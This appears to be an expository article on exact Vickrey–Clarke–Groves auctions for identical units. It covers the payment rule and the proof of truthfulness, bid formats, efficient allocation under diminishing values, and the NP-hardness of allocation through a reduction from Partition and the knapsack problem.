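# Computing exact VCG auctions: hardness, the multiple-choice knapsack problem, and truthfulness

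## What a VCG auction asks the auctioneer to compute

A Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction is a sealed-bid auction in which the auctioneer gives the goods to the combination of bidders who together value them most, and charges each winner the loss that its presence causes the other bidders. With these charges, no bidder can gain by misreporting what the goods are worth to it. This guarantee requires the auctioneer to find the best combination, not just a good one. That is easy when a single painting is for sale, because the auctioneer only has to find the highest bid, but it can take a very long computation when there are a million identical units and bidders want different quantities.

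VCG stands for Vickrey, Clarke and Groves. Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, proposed the single-item version and a scheme for selling many identical units. Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, proposed the same kind of charge for goods shared by a whole community, and Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, proposed one for a firm whose managers have information that its head lacks.

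### Units, bidders, welfare

The seller has m identical units of one good and faces n bidders. *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Nisan 2014), a survey built around this problem, gives bonds, packets on a communication link and online advertising slots as examples, and some of these sales involve billions of units. The model also covers a divisible resource, with m set by how finely the auctioneer is willing to divide it.

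Each bidder i has a valuation v_i(k), the amount of money that receiving k units is worth to bidder i. Nisan assumes only that receiving no units is worth nothing, so v_i(0) = 0, and that extra units never reduce the value, so v_i(k) ≤ v_i(k+1). The second unit may therefore be worth more than the first. For example, a firm that needs two machines to run a process may have no use for one. Only bidder i knows its valuation.

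If bidder i receives x_i units and pays p_i, its utility is v_i(x_i) − p_i, which it tries to maximize. Welfare is the total value bidders place on what they receive, v_1(x_1) + … + v_n(x_n). It excludes payments because they only move money from bidders to the seller. The auctioneer here wants to maximize welfare and does not care about revenue, which is a real restriction because many sellers care mainly about revenue.

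The rest of this section uses an example with four units and three bidders. Bidder B is the one that needs two units or none.

| Value of | 1 unit | 2 units | 3 units | 4 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder A | 6 | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| Bidder B | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Bidder C | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The best allocation gives one unit to A, two to B and one to C, for a welfare of 6 + 9 + 5 = 20. If B gets nothing, the best welfare from A and C is 17.

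Writing a valuation out in full takes m numbers, so bidders need a shorter way to state their bids when m is large. The problem is worse when the items all differ, because a bidder may then have a separate value for every subset of them. That means about a thousand numbers per bidder for ten items and a million for twenty (Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2019, *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design*).

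### The allocation rule and the payment

Every bidder reports a valuation, true or not. Write v̂_j for what bidder j reports. The auctioneer then does two things.

First it chooses the allocation x = (x_1, …, x_n), with x_1 + … + x_n ≤ m, that maximises reported welfare:

$$\sum_{j} \hat v_j(x_j).$$

Then it charges each bidder i

$$p_i = W_{-i} - \sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j(x_j),$$

where W_{−i} is the highest reported welfare the other bidders could reach if they had all m units to themselves. The payment is the others' best welfare without bidder i, minus the others' welfare in the allocation the auctioneer actually chose. Economists call this difference the bidder's externality.

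In the example, if A were absent, B and C would get two units each, for a total value of 9 + 7 = 16. With A present, their total is 9 + 5 = 14, so A pays the difference, 2. Without B, A and C would get 17 instead of 11, so B pays 6. Without C, A and B would get 19 instead of 15, so C pays 4.

A and C each win one unit of the same good, but they pay different prices under the VCG rule. A pays 2 because its unit would otherwise go to C, who values a second unit at 2. C pays 4 because its unit would otherwise go to A, who values a second unit at 4. In general, no single price per unit reproduces VCG payments.

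### The proof that honest bidding is best

An auction is truthful if reporting one's true valuation is at least as good as any other report, whatever the others bid. Bidder i therefore doesn't need to guess its rivals' values, honesty or competence. Requiring truthfulness is no stricter than requiring that each bidder have a strategy that is best whatever the rivals do, though Nisan concedes that it may look excessive. If an auction has such strategies, the auctioneer can build them into the rules and let bidders report their values.

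To prove that VCG has this property, consider bidder i and fix the other bidders' reports arbitrarily. Let x be the allocation when i reports its true valuation v_i, and let z be the allocation when i reports something else. Bidder i's utility from the false report is its true value for z_i units minus its payment. Substituting the payment formula gives line (1) below, and the rest follows in three steps.

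$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{utility from lying} &= v_i(z_i) + \sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j(z_j) - W_{-i} &&(1)\\
&\le \max_{y}\Big[v_i(y_i) + \sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j(y_j)\Big] - W_{-i} &&(2)\\
&= v_i(x_i) + \sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j(x_j) - W_{-i} &&(3)\\
&= \text{utility from honesty} &&(4)
\end{aligned}
$$

Line (2) holds because z is one of the feasible allocations y over which the maximum is taken. Only line (3) uses exact optimality. It states that when i is honest, the auctioneer's chosen allocation x attains that maximum. If the auctioneer's method only gets close to the maximum, the equals sign in line (3) becomes "greater than or equal to", the chain of comparisons breaks, and the proof no longer shows whether lying benefits i. Line (4) is the payment formula again. Ausubel and Milgrom prove the theorem in essentially these four lines in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*.

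An allocation error that is small relative to total welfare can still be as large as a bidder's entire profit. In the example, C's profit is 5 − 4 = 1, which is 5 per cent of the total welfare, so a method that is off by 5 per cent can be off by that whole amount.

The proof of truthfulness holds for any value of W_{−i} that bidder i cannot influence. Without this term, the auctioneer would pay each bidder the welfare of the others, which in the example means paying 14, 11 and 15, or 40 in total, to sell goods worth 20. With it, no bidder's payment is negative, because the others' share of the chosen allocation is one of the options they would have had without i. No honest bidder loses money either, because its utility is the best welfare with i present minus the best welfare without i, and adding a bidder who can always receive zero units cannot lower the maximum.

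Another way to see why lying fails is to think of the rule as offering each bidder a private price list. The price of k units to A is what the others lose when k of the four units are taken away, which is 2, 7, 11 and 16 for one, two, three and four units. A's report cannot change these prices, only how many units A gets. At these prices A's profit would be 4, 3, 1 or −3, so A wants one unit, and an auctioneer that maximises welfare gives it one. If A exaggerated its need and got two units, it would pay 5 more for something worth 4 more. Maximising welfare therefore gives each bidder the most profitable option on its list. If the auctioneer optimises badly and picks the wrong option, the bidder has a reason to misreport.

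### One unit, and where the rule came from

With m = 1, welfare is the winner's value, so the unit goes to the highest bidder. Without the winner, the others' welfare would be the second-highest bid, but with the winner present it is zero. The winner pays the difference, which is the second-highest bid. A loser pays nothing, because the highest bidder would have won anyway. In Ausubel and Milgrom's example, the bids are 10 and 8, and the winner pays 8. This is the second-price, or Vickrey, auction.

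Vickrey argued directly that bidders should bid their full value. A lower bid cannot reduce the price, since someone else's bid sets it, and can only lose the item at a price that would have been worth paying. A higher bid wins in additional cases, but in all of them the price is more than the item is worth. He also recognized that this argument can fail with several units if every winner pays a uniform price equal to the first rejected bid. Bidders who want one unit each still bid honestly, but a bidder who wants two may find that its bid for the second unit sets the price of the first. His remedy was to calculate a separate charge for each winner. If each further unit is worth less to a buyer than the one before, as he assumed, a bidder who wins k units pays the sum of its competitors' k highest rejected bids. In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom, a bidder who wins two units when those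 bids are 12 and 11 pays 23.

Clarke addressed free riders, who understate how much they want a public good so that others will pay for it. He split each person's contribution into a fixed part, which depends only on what everybody else reports, and a variable part that follows the demand the others have revealed. Groves considered the head of a conglomerate who must rely on reports from the managers of its subunits. Each manager receives its own unit's profit plus the profit that the head expects all the other units to make, less a constant. Every manager then shares the head's objective and gains nothing by lying. Groves's extended example is a resource manager dividing one scarce resource among several enterprises, which is the problem of this section without an auction. The general form of VCG combines these ideas and drops Vickrey's assumption of diminishing values. Dropping that assumption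 makes VCG widely applicable but also makes the allocation step hard.

VCG does not appeal to every seller, even though it encourages honest bidding and produces high welfare. Ausubel and Milgrom describe a sale of two licences in which one bidder would pay $2 billion for the pair and nothing for a single licence, while two others would each pay $2 billion for one. The two small bidders win and each pays zero, because the licences would be worth $2 billion in total to the other bidders whether they could have one or both. Ausubel and Milgrom regard this as decisive against VCG in most practical applications. They also doubt that computational difficulty alone explains why so few sellers use it, so a fast algorithm would remove only one of several obstacles.

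An auctioneer who keeps the exact allocation cannot simply replace the VCG payments with lower ones or ones that are easier to compute. Building on work by Green and Laffont and by Holmström, Ausubel and Milgrom show that, under mild conditions on bidders' possible valuations, VCG is the only auction based on reported valuations that is truthful, always maximises welfare and charges losers nothing.

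### Counting the optimisations

The allocation takes one optimisation over all the bidders. Each payment needs W_{−i}, which takes another optimisation with bidder i left out. Nisan counts n + 1 optimisations, but the auctioneer usually needs fewer because a bidder who receives nothing pays nothing. If x_i = 0, the chosen allocation is also optimal for the other bidders alone, so the two terms of the payment cancel. The auctioneer therefore solves one problem for the allocation and one for each of the at most m winners. The four-unit example takes four optimisations.

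In an auction with thousands of winners, repeating the optimisation for each winner can take a long time even when a single optimisation is quick. *Inference Auctions* (2026) studies a platform that uses VCG payments and whose users bid over the schedule on which it processes their requests. If each user has one request, computing the payments one user at a time takes time quadratic in the number of requests, and the paper gives a faster method that avoids starting afresh for each user. In a sale of identical units, deleting a bidder and setting its reported values to zero give the same W_{−i}, since a bidder with no value for the units can get none. In the scheduling auction the two differ, and deleting users would require the platform to pay some of them.

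Each optimisation is a search over a very large set. Ten bidders can share up to 100 units in about 47 trillion ways. Even when each bidder wants one fixed bundle or nothing, so the auctioneer only has to decide who wins, n bidders give 2^n possible sets of winners. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen say that checking them all becomes infeasible at around 50 bidders. But a large set doesn't by itself make the problem hard. For many problems with astronomically many candidates, an algorithm can find the best one after checking very few of them.

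### What counts as fast

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the length of its input. With n = 50 bidders, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs 2,500 of them, and one that takes 2^n needs about a million billion. A polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow, since n^100 is also a polynomial, but Nisan notes that the ones in his survey have small exponents and small constants.

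The length of the input is the number of digits needed to write it down. A bid of $3 million for 500 million bonds fits on one line, and the number of units, m = 1,000,000,000, takes ten decimal digits or thirty binary ones. An algorithm that performs one step for every unit therefore takes a billion steps on an input a few lines long, and each further decimal digit in m makes it ten times slower. So the running time of an efficient auction algorithm should depend on log m, which is roughly the number of digits in m, and not on m itself. For bids that the auctioneer can only query, Nisan's standard is a running time polynomial in n, log m and the number of digits of precision in the values.

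He also notes that any workable bidding format will be far shorter than a list of m values, and that an algorithm allowed m steps could ask for the whole list, which defeats the purpose of having a format. The standard table-filling method for finding the best allocation is also impractical when m is large. It takes on the order of n·m² steps, which is a trillion steps per bidder for a million units.

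Algorithms of that type run in pseudo-polynomial time, which means their running time is polynomial in the value of the numbers in the input, here m, but not in the number of digits needed to write them. They can still be practical. With a thousand units, n·m² is a million steps per bidder, which a laptop can do almost instantly. Nisan cautions that computation becomes a real bottleneck in auctions of identical units only for very large m, whereas in auctions of many different items it does so at quite ordinary sizes.

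### What a reduction proves

Much of what researchers know about the difficulty of the allocation problem comes from comparing it with other problems through reductions. A reduction translates problem X into problem Y, so that a solver for Y also solves X. For example, computing VCG payments reduces to computing best allocations, because the auctioneer can find W_{−i} by removing bidder i and running the allocation program on the remaining auction. A fast program for allocations therefore also gives a fast way to compute payments.

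A reduction from X to Y proves that X is no harder than Y, apart from the work of translating instances of X into instances of Y. So if X is hard, Y is hard too, but X can be easy even when Y is hard. For example, the one-unit auction reduces trivially to the general auction because it is a special case, yet solving it takes only one pass through the bids.

Rewriting an auction as a packing problem lets us use the packing problem's algorithms, but it gives no evidence that the auction is hard. To show that, we have to write every instance of a problem already believed to be hard as an auction. Even then, we have shown only that the auction is hard in the worst case if the other problem is, and plenty of actual auctions may remain easy.

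The translation from X to Y also has to be fast. Writing a separate line for every possible quantity takes m steps before any solving starts. A reduction that preserves the best allocation may not preserve nearly best ones, so an approximate answer to Y may be a poor answer to X. The reduction also doesn't establish anything about incentives, because bidders appear in the translated problem only as data.

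### Three requirements

In a textbook lecture on single-item auctions, Roughgarden asks three things of a good design: strong incentive guarantees, strong performance guarantees and computational efficiency. The second-price auction has all three. For auctions of identical units, these goals become truthfulness, exact welfare maximization and fast computation. Brown University course notes on VCG start from a similar list but initially set the computational goal aside to arrive at the mechanism.

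Truthfulness, speed and exact welfare maximization do not all conflict with one another in the same way. Truthfulness and speed are easy to combine if welfare does not matter: an auctioneer who ignores the bids and gives everything to a randomly chosen bidder is fast, and nobody gains by lying. Exact welfare maximization and speed conflict even when every valuation is public, because the allocation problem is hard in general. Truthfulness becomes part of this conflict through line (3) of the proof. An auctioneer who knew the true valuations but had too little time could settle for an allocation within 1 per cent of the best, and fast algorithms of that quality exist for identical units. But Nisan reports that with essentially every such algorithm, bidders can gain by lying if the algorithm is used in the VCG formula.

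## How bidders state their values, and when allocation is easy

The most direct way for a bidder to state its valuation is a full table of v(1), v(2) and so on up to v(m), which works when m is small. *Ginseng* (Funaro, Agmon Ben-Yehuda and Schuster, 2016) describes a system that auctions a processor's cache, its fast on-chip memory, to the virtual machines that share it. The cache is divided into slices called ways. Each virtual machine states a value for every possible number of ways, and the host runs a new VCG auction every 10 seconds.

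A table would be too long for a billion bonds. Nisan points out that no format can express every possible valuation in fewer than m numbers, so a more compact format can shorten only some of them.

### Bid formats

The shortest useful bid is a single-minded bid, which consists of a quantity and a value. Bidder B in the four-unit example, who needs two units or none, would submit (2, 9). A bidder using this format cannot say that it would also take one unit for less money.

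A step bid lists several such pairs, called options. The bid (2, 7), (5, 23) gives a value of 0 to one unit, 7 to two, three or four units, and 23 to five or more. The value v(k) is the highest value among the options that ask for k units or fewer. The bidder can win at most one option, so computer scientists call this XOR ("exclusive or") bidding. Dobzinski and Nisan (2014), in *Mechanisms for Multi-Unit Auctions*, call such a bidder k-minded, where k is the number of options. Hossain and Ahmed (2026), in *XOR Bidding and Knapsack Formulations for HPC Network Resource Allocation*, propose the format for supercomputing centres with too little bandwidth for incoming data. Each experiment's bid lists several data rates with a value for each, and the centre grants the experiment at most one.

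Step bids can represent any valuation, but they are long when the value rises with every unit. A bidder who values each unit at $1 needs m steps. A piecewise-linear bid avoids this by listing marginal values. The marginal value of the k-th unit is v(k) − v(k−1), the amount that unit adds. The piecewise-linear bid (2, 7), (5, 23) means that each of the first two units adds 7, each of the next three adds 23, and further units add nothing. The values of one to five units are then 7, 14, 37, 60 and 83. (Nisan's formal definition starts each marginal value at the listed quantity instead of ending it there, but the figures in his example follow the rule given here.) The bidder who values each unit at $1 needs only the pair (m, 1).

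Any step bid converts into a piecewise-linear bid at most twice as long. The step bid above becomes (1, 0), (2, 7), (4, 0), (5, 16), in which only the second and fifth units add value. Converting a piecewise-linear bid into a step bid can multiply its length by m. Piecewise-linear bids are long when the marginal value changes at every unit, as it does for v(k) = √k.

*Approximately-Strategyproof and Tractable Multi-Unit Auctions* (Kothari, Parkes and Suri, 2002) also uses lists of quantities and prices, but each unit price applies to every unit bought. In its example, a buyer offers $10 a unit for 5 to 9 units, $8 for 10 to 19 and $7 for 20 to 25. Nine units are worth $90 to this buyer and ten are worth $80, which breaks the usual assumption that an extra unit never lowers the value. The format also lets a buyer set a minimum purchase, here five units, below which the value is zero.

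Finally, the auctioneer can treat each valuation as a black box and ask questions about it. The simplest question is a value query, in which the auctioneer names a quantity k and receives v(k). The box could contain any of the formats above, or a computer program that calculates the bidder's value. For a piecewise-linear bid, the answer takes a few multiplications, such as 2 × 7 + 2 × 23 = 60 for four units, however large the quantities are. A black box has no bid length, so researchers count the questions instead. Each answer gives only one value, so unless the auctioneer knows something about the valuation's shape, the value could jump at any quantity not yet asked about.

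| Format | Length of one bid | What it cannot express concisely |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | m numbers | Anything, once m is large |
| Single-minded | 2 numbers | Interest in any second quantity |
| Step bid with t options | 2t numbers | A value that rises with every unit |
| Piecewise-linear bid with t pieces | 2t numbers | A marginal value that changes with every unit |
| Black box | None; the cost is the number of questions | The whole valuation, unless its shape is known |

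The communication model allows much stronger questions than value queries. The auctioneer may ask anything about one bidder's valuation, such as which odd number of units maximises v₁(k) − k², as long as the answer is short. The auctioneer cannot ask in a single question how best to split the units between two bidders, because the answer depends on both valuations. Nisan uses value queries for algorithms, because an algorithm that needs only these works with every format in the table. He uses the stronger questions for impossibility proofs, because a limit that holds even for them also holds for any realistic format.

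### Diminishing marginal values

The allocation problem is easy when every bidder's marginal values diminish, so that each further unit adds no more than the one before:

$$v_i(1) - v_i(0) \;\ge\; v_i(2) - v_i(1) \;\ge\; \dots \;\ge\; v_i(m) - v_i(m-1).$$

Economists call such a valuation concave or downward-sloping. It describes a buyer who puts the first unit to its best use, the second to the next best, and so on.

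With valuations like these, the auctioneer can hand out the units one at a time, each to the bidder with the highest marginal value for it. Suppose there are four units. Bidder 1 has marginal values 9, 6 and 2, bidder 2 has 8, 5 and 1, and neither values a fourth unit. Bidder 1 gets the first unit (value 9), bidder 2 the second (8), bidder 1 the third (6) and bidder 2 the fourth (5). Each wins two units, and welfare is 9 + 8 + 6 + 5 = 28.

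No other allocation has higher welfare, because the welfare of any allocation is the sum of at most four marginal values from the two lists, and 9, 8, 6 and 5 are the four largest. The auctioneer can collect these four together because values are diminishing, so a bidder's first unit is always worth at least as much as its second. Without this property, the method can miss the best allocation. In the earlier example, B's marginal values are 0 and then 9. The method never gives B a first unit, so it never reaches the 9, and it ends with a welfare of 17 when 20 is possible.

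This greedy method takes at least one step per unit, which is too slow for a billion units. Nisan describes a faster way to reach the same result, in which the auctioneer searches for a clearing price. This is a price per unit at which the bidders together want exactly m units. At a price of p, a bidder with diminishing values wants every unit whose marginal value is at least p.

In the example, a price of 7 is too high because each bidder wants only one unit. A price of 1.5 is too low because bidder 1 wants three units and bidder 2 wants two. Any price above 2 and up to 5 clears the market. Binary search finds such a price by repeatedly halving the range of possible prices. Here the range starts as 0 to 9, since 9 is the highest value any bidder places on a first unit, and the first guess, 4.5, clears the market.

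### Why a clearing price gives the best allocation

Let x_i be the number of units bidder i wants at the clearing price p. Each of these units adds at least p to the bidder's value, and any further unit would add less than p, so no other quantity gives bidder i a larger profit at this price. Now take any other allocation that gives k_i units to each bidder i and uses at most m units in total. Then

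$$
\begin{aligned}
\sum_i v_i(x_i) - pm &= \sum_i \big[v_i(x_i) - p\,x_i\big] \\
&\ge \sum_i \big[v_i(k_i) - p\,k_i\big] \\
&\ge \sum_i v_i(k_i) - pm.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line holds because the bidders together want exactly m units at this price. The second holds because each bidder has its most profitable quantity, and the third because the other allocation uses at most m units. Adding pm to both ends shows that the other allocation has no higher welfare. In the example, at a price of 4.5, bidder 1's profit is 15 − 9 = 6 and bidder 2's is 13 − 9 = 4, so no allocation can have a welfare above 6 + 4 + 4 × 4.5 = 28.

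This argument needs only a price at which the bidders' favourite quantities add up to m. Diminishing values guarantee that such a price exists, because total demand then falls one unit at a time as the price rises, apart from ties. Without them, demand can drop from above m to below it. Suppose the seller in the earlier example had three units instead of four. Up to a price of 4.5, B wants two units and A and C want at least one each, so demand is four or more. Just above 4.5, B wants nothing and demand is two, so no price makes demand exactly three.

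Ties between marginal values also make demand jump. If two bidders value their last unit at 5, demand falls by two as the price passes 5. Nisan breaks ties by adding tiny amounts to the values. An auctioneer can also divide the remaining units among the tied bidders in any way, because a bidder with diminishing values who is indifferent to buying a block of units at some price is also indifferent to buying any part of it.

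### Why the time depends on log m

Because marginal values only fall, the auctioneer can use binary search to find how many units a bidder wants at price p. The auctioneer first checks the middle unit. If its marginal value is at least p, the bidder wants that unit and all the ones before it, and the search continues in the upper half. Otherwise, it continues in the lower half. Each check takes two value queries and halves the remaining range, so a sale of a billion units takes about 30 checks.

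The auctioneer repeats this search for every bidder at every price tried, and the number of prices is about the number of binary digits in a value. With 1,000 bidders, values of 40 binary digits and a billion units, that takes 40 × 1,000 × 30 = 1.2 million checks. The running time therefore grows with log m rather than m, as Nisan's standard for an efficient algorithm requires. The search would fail if marginal values could rise again later in the list, because checking the middle unit would not reliably rule out either half.

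### VCG payments in the easy case

We can use the clearing price to find the allocation, but the bidders don't pay it. If bidder 1 were absent, bidder 2 would get all four units, worth 8 + 5 + 1 = 14. With bidder 1 present, bidder 2 gets two units worth 13, so bidder 1 pays the difference of 1. If bidder 2 were absent, bidder 1 would get four units worth 17 instead of two worth 15, so bidder 2 pays 2. At a clearing price, each bidder would pay between 4 and 10 for two units.

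The payments can also be computed unit by unit, as in Vickrey's rule, with each winner paying the rival bid that each of its units displaces. Bidder 1's first unit displaces nothing, since bidder 2 has no use for a fourth unit, and its second displaces a bid of 1, so bidder 1 pays 0 + 1. By the same reasoning, bidder 2 pays 0 + 2. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) uses this to show that, for a bidder with diminishing values, the auction amounts to a separate second-price auction for each unit, so the bidder has no reason to misstate any unit's value.

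The example also shows the weakness Vickrey saw in a uniform price. If the seller charged everyone the highest rejected bid, 2 per unit, each bidder would pay 4. Bidder 1 made that bid for its third unit, so it could lower the price to 1 and pay 2 by claiming that a third unit is worth nothing to it.

Ausubel's ascending "clinching" auction of 2004 reaches the VCG result without requiring bidders to report complete valuations. The price rises from zero, and bidders say how many units they want at each price. As soon as a bidder's rivals together want fewer than m units, the bidder clinches, or wins, the leftover units at the current price. In the example, each bidder wants three of the four units at a price just above zero, so each clinches one unit for nothing. At a price of 1, bidder 2 drops its third unit and bidder 1 clinches a second unit for 1. At 2, bidder 1 drops its third unit, bidder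 2 clinches a second unit for 2, and the sale ends. *Iterative Vickrey Auctions via Linear Programming* (2025) presents a systematic way to derive alternatives to Ausubel's design.

### Evidence against diminishing values

The fast methods are useful only if real bidders have concave valuations. Funaro, Agmon Ben-Yehuda and Schuster (2019), in *Efficient Multi-Resource, Multi-Unit VCG Auction*, call this requirement unrealistic for cloud customers, whose valuations have several inflection points, where the curve changes from flattening to steepening or back. They attribute these points to the layers of the hardware. The valuation curve for processor time can have inflection points where a program moves from one core to several and then to several chips, and the curve for memory can have them between cache, main memory and storage. They cite earlier performance studies for this, but simulate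 the valuations in their own experiments. They also think five inflection points in one resource would be unrealistically many, so they expect curves with only a few.

In *Ginseng*, another paper by the same research group, about an auction of main memory, Agmon Ben-Yehuda, Posener and colleagues tested memcached, a widely used program that keeps data in memory for quick retrieval. Its performance rose with memory roughly as a step, which they attribute to the way an operating system swaps data out when memory runs short. They also wrote a version that adjusts its own memory use. Its performance curve was concave on a tuned machine, but with default settings a network bottleneck made it neither concave nor always rising. This is only one program, but it shows that a machine's settings can make a customer's valuation non-concave.

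A concave performance curve doesn't guarantee a concave valuation either, because a customer's income may rise faster than performance. Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues give the example of online games and social networks, where memory needs grow with the number of users but income grows with the square of that number.

*A Dynamic Auction for Spectrum Sharing*, by Bae, Beigman and colleagues, gives a different example, in which a high-power broadcaster shares a frequency band with smaller users and can pay to reduce their interference. Signal quality depends on the broadcaster's power divided by noise plus interference, so removing a given amount of interference improves quality most when little is left. Each equal reduction is therefore worth more than the last, unless the broadcaster's returns from better quality diminish quickly enough.

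### Relaxing the requirement

Some auction designs for a single resource require concave valuations, including the network bandwidth auctions of Lazar and Semret (1999) and Maillé and Tuffin (2004). Others partly relax this requirement.

Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues allow valuations that are concave except in a few places. Each customer bids one price per unit of memory, a maximum quantity and a list of forbidden ranges, which are quantities it doesn't want at that price. For example, a customer might bid for up to 2,200 MB but rule out anything between 1,700 and 2,000 MB. The host serves the highest prices first. If the last customer served would end up inside one of its forbidden ranges, the host tries two alternatives, one with that customer above the range and one with it below.

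Each forbidden range can double the number of cases, so the worst-case time grows as n²·2^F, where F is the total number of forbidden ranges in the bids. With one range for each of 23 customers, 2^F is about eight million. In practice, ordinary memcached needed one forbidden range and the adjustable programs needed none. The computation took less than a second with 23 customers.

The short bid also loses part of the benefit of VCG. Once a customer has chosen an exact quantity, the best price for it to bid is its true average value per unit. But the bidding software chooses that quantity by estimating prices from recent auctions, which bidders don't need to do under full VCG.

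Bae and colleagues allow one bidder to have any increasing valuation, provided that all the others are concave. In Ausubel's auction, such a bidder may suddenly want nothing above a certain price, although it has already clinched some units. Their Fallback auction lets only this bidder go back to the earlier price at which its profit was highest. The bidder keeps what it had clinched by then, and the rest goes to the other bidders. The main theorem describes an equilibrium among bidders who know one another's valuations, which is a weaker guarantee than truthfulness.

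Both relaxations have limits when buyers set minimum orders. A buyer who would pay $10 a unit but wants at least five has marginal values of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 50, followed by 10 for each further unit. The Fallback auction can take only one such buyer. Forbidden ranges let every buyer set a minimum by ruling out all smaller quantities, but each minimum adds a range and can double the worst-case running time. Kothari and colleagues note that once buyers can set such minimums, the classical knapsack problem is a special case of the auctioneer's task.

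## Why finding the best allocation is hard in general

When a bidder's marginal values rise somewhere along its list, there may be no clearing price, and the auctioneer needs another way to find the best allocation. No known method does this in polynomial time for every auction. If a standard conjecture in computer science is true, no such method exists, even when every bidder submits only one quantity and one value, the shortest useful bid. If the auctioneer can learn valuations only by asking bidders questions, a polynomial-time method is impossible whether or not the conjecture is true.

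### The auction as a knapsack problem

Suppose every bidder is single-minded, and bidder i bids p_i for k_i units. The auctioneer then only has to choose a set S of winners:

$$\max_{S} \sum_{i\in S} p_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in S} k_i \le m.$$

This is the knapsack problem, in which a hiker whose pack holds m kilograms chooses among items with weights k_i and values p_i. Every bidder corresponds to an item and every item to a bidder, so, as Dobzinski and Nisan remark, the auction is a restatement of the knapsack problem. Any proof that the knapsack problem is hard therefore also proves that the auction is hard.

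Serving bidders in order of the price they offer per unit does not always give the best allocation. Suppose there are 10 units, one bidder who offers 7 for 6 units, and two bidders who each offer 5 for 5 units. The first bidder offers the most per unit, but serving it leaves only 4 units, too few for either of the others, so welfare is 7. Serving the other two instead gives a welfare of 10.

### What NP-hard means

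P is the class of yes/no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Given a target W, the auction becomes the yes/no problem of whether some allocation has a welfare of at least W. This problem is in NP because a list of the winners proves a "yes", and checking the list only takes adding up their quantities and values. Finding the winners may take far longer than checking them.

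A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would therefore solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, so P would equal NP. Most computer scientists conjecture that P ≠ NP. To show that a problem is NP-hard, it is enough to reduce one known NP-hard problem to it in polynomial time, because such reductions can be chained.

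The known problem here is Partition, which Richard Karp proved NP-hard in 1972. The problem is to decide whether a list of positive whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. For 3, 5, 6 and 8 the answer is yes, because 3 + 8 = 5 + 6. Trying every split of four numbers takes a few seconds, but 100 numbers can be split in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways.

### From Partition to the auction

The total of 3, 5, 6 and 8 is 22, so each half would have to add up to 11. The list becomes a knapsack problem if each number is an item whose weight and value both equal that number, and the knapsack holds 11. The knapsack problem becomes an auction if each item is a single-minded bidder and 11 units are for sale.

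| Number | Knapsack item | Bidder |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | weight 3, value 3 | wants 3 units, values them at 3 |
| 5 | weight 5, value 5 | wants 5 units, values them at 5 |
| 6 | weight 6, value 6 | wants 6 units, values them at 6 |
| 8 | weight 8, value 8 | wants 8 units, values them at 8 |

Each winner's value equals the number of units it wants, so welfare is the number of units that the winners use. It cannot be more than 11. It reaches 11 exactly when the list splits into equal halves, which takes an argument in each direction:

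- If the list splits into equal halves, the bidders in one half together want exactly 11 units. Selling to them gives a welfare of 11.
- If some allocation has a welfare of 11, the winners' numbers add up to 11. The losers' numbers then add up to 22 − 11 = 11, so winners and losers form equal halves.

The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 10 add up to 24, so the auctioneer has 12 units to sell. The best welfare is 11, from selling to the bidders who want 5 and 6 units. This is less than 12, so the numbers can't be split into two groups with equal sums.

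The same construction works for any list. If the list's total is odd, the answer to Partition is no. Otherwise, we build the auction by adding up the list, halving the total and copying each number twice, which takes polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for the auction would therefore solve Partition in polynomial time, so finding the best allocation is NP-hard.

All the bidders in this proof offer the same price per unit, so ranking them by price doesn't help. The difficulty comes entirely from filling the supply exactly. The proof uses only the maximum welfare, not the list of winners, so computing that number alone is NP-hard.

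Computing a single VCG payment can be NP-hard even when the allocation is obvious. If a fifth bidder wants all 11 units and values them at 12, it wins, because the other four can reach a total value of at most 11. It pays the highest welfare the other four could achieve without it, which is 11 if the list splits equally and less if it doesn't.

The proof also covers step bids and piecewise-linear bids, because both can express a single-minded bid. A step bid uses one option, and a piecewise-linear bid uses the pairs (k − 1, 0) and (k, p), which put the whole value on the k-th unit.

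### The assumption behind the proof

Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP. In November 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, a related statement about computing polynomials using only addition and multiplication. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in a blog post (*VP ≠ VNP*, Computational Complexity, 2026) that this does not settle P versus NP, because computations limited to those two operations could be much weaker than ordinary ones. He thinks a resolution of P versus NP is still far out of reach.

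Nisan points out that if P = NP, the auctioneer would have a polynomial-time algorithm. The auctioneer could test whether a welfare of at least W is reachable, find the highest reachable W by binary search, and then fix the bidders' quantities one at a time, checking which choices keep that W reachable. For written bids, an efficient exact algorithm therefore exists if and only if P = NP.

### The difficulty needs large numbers

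Partition is easy when its numbers are small. If the list has 100 numbers, none above 1,000, half the total is at most 50,000. A table with one entry for each bidder and each number of units then has at most 5 million entries, and a computer can fill it almost instantly. If each of the 100 numbers has 40 digits instead, the list still fits on a couple of pages, but half the total can have 42 digits, and no computer could store the table.

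A problem is weakly NP-hard if it is NP-hard but has a pseudo-polynomial algorithm like this one. Strongly NP-hard problems stay hard even when every number in the input is small. The knapsack problem and the auction of identical units are only weakly NP-hard.

The auction is hard only when both the quantities and the values have many digits. Another exact method runs in time polynomial in the range of the values, however many units are for sale, so it is fast when only the quantities are large. Nisan's approximation scheme builds on this method by rounding the values. The reduction from Partition meets both conditions because it uses each large number as both a quantity and a value.

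The problem's hardness also depends on having many bidders. If each of three bidders submits a step bid with ten options, the auctioneer can try all 11³ = 1,331 combinations, counting "nothing" as an eleventh option. With 50 such bidders, the number of combinations has 53 digits. Dobzinski and Nisan use this kind of exhaustive search as a polynomial-time algorithm for any fixed number of bidders.

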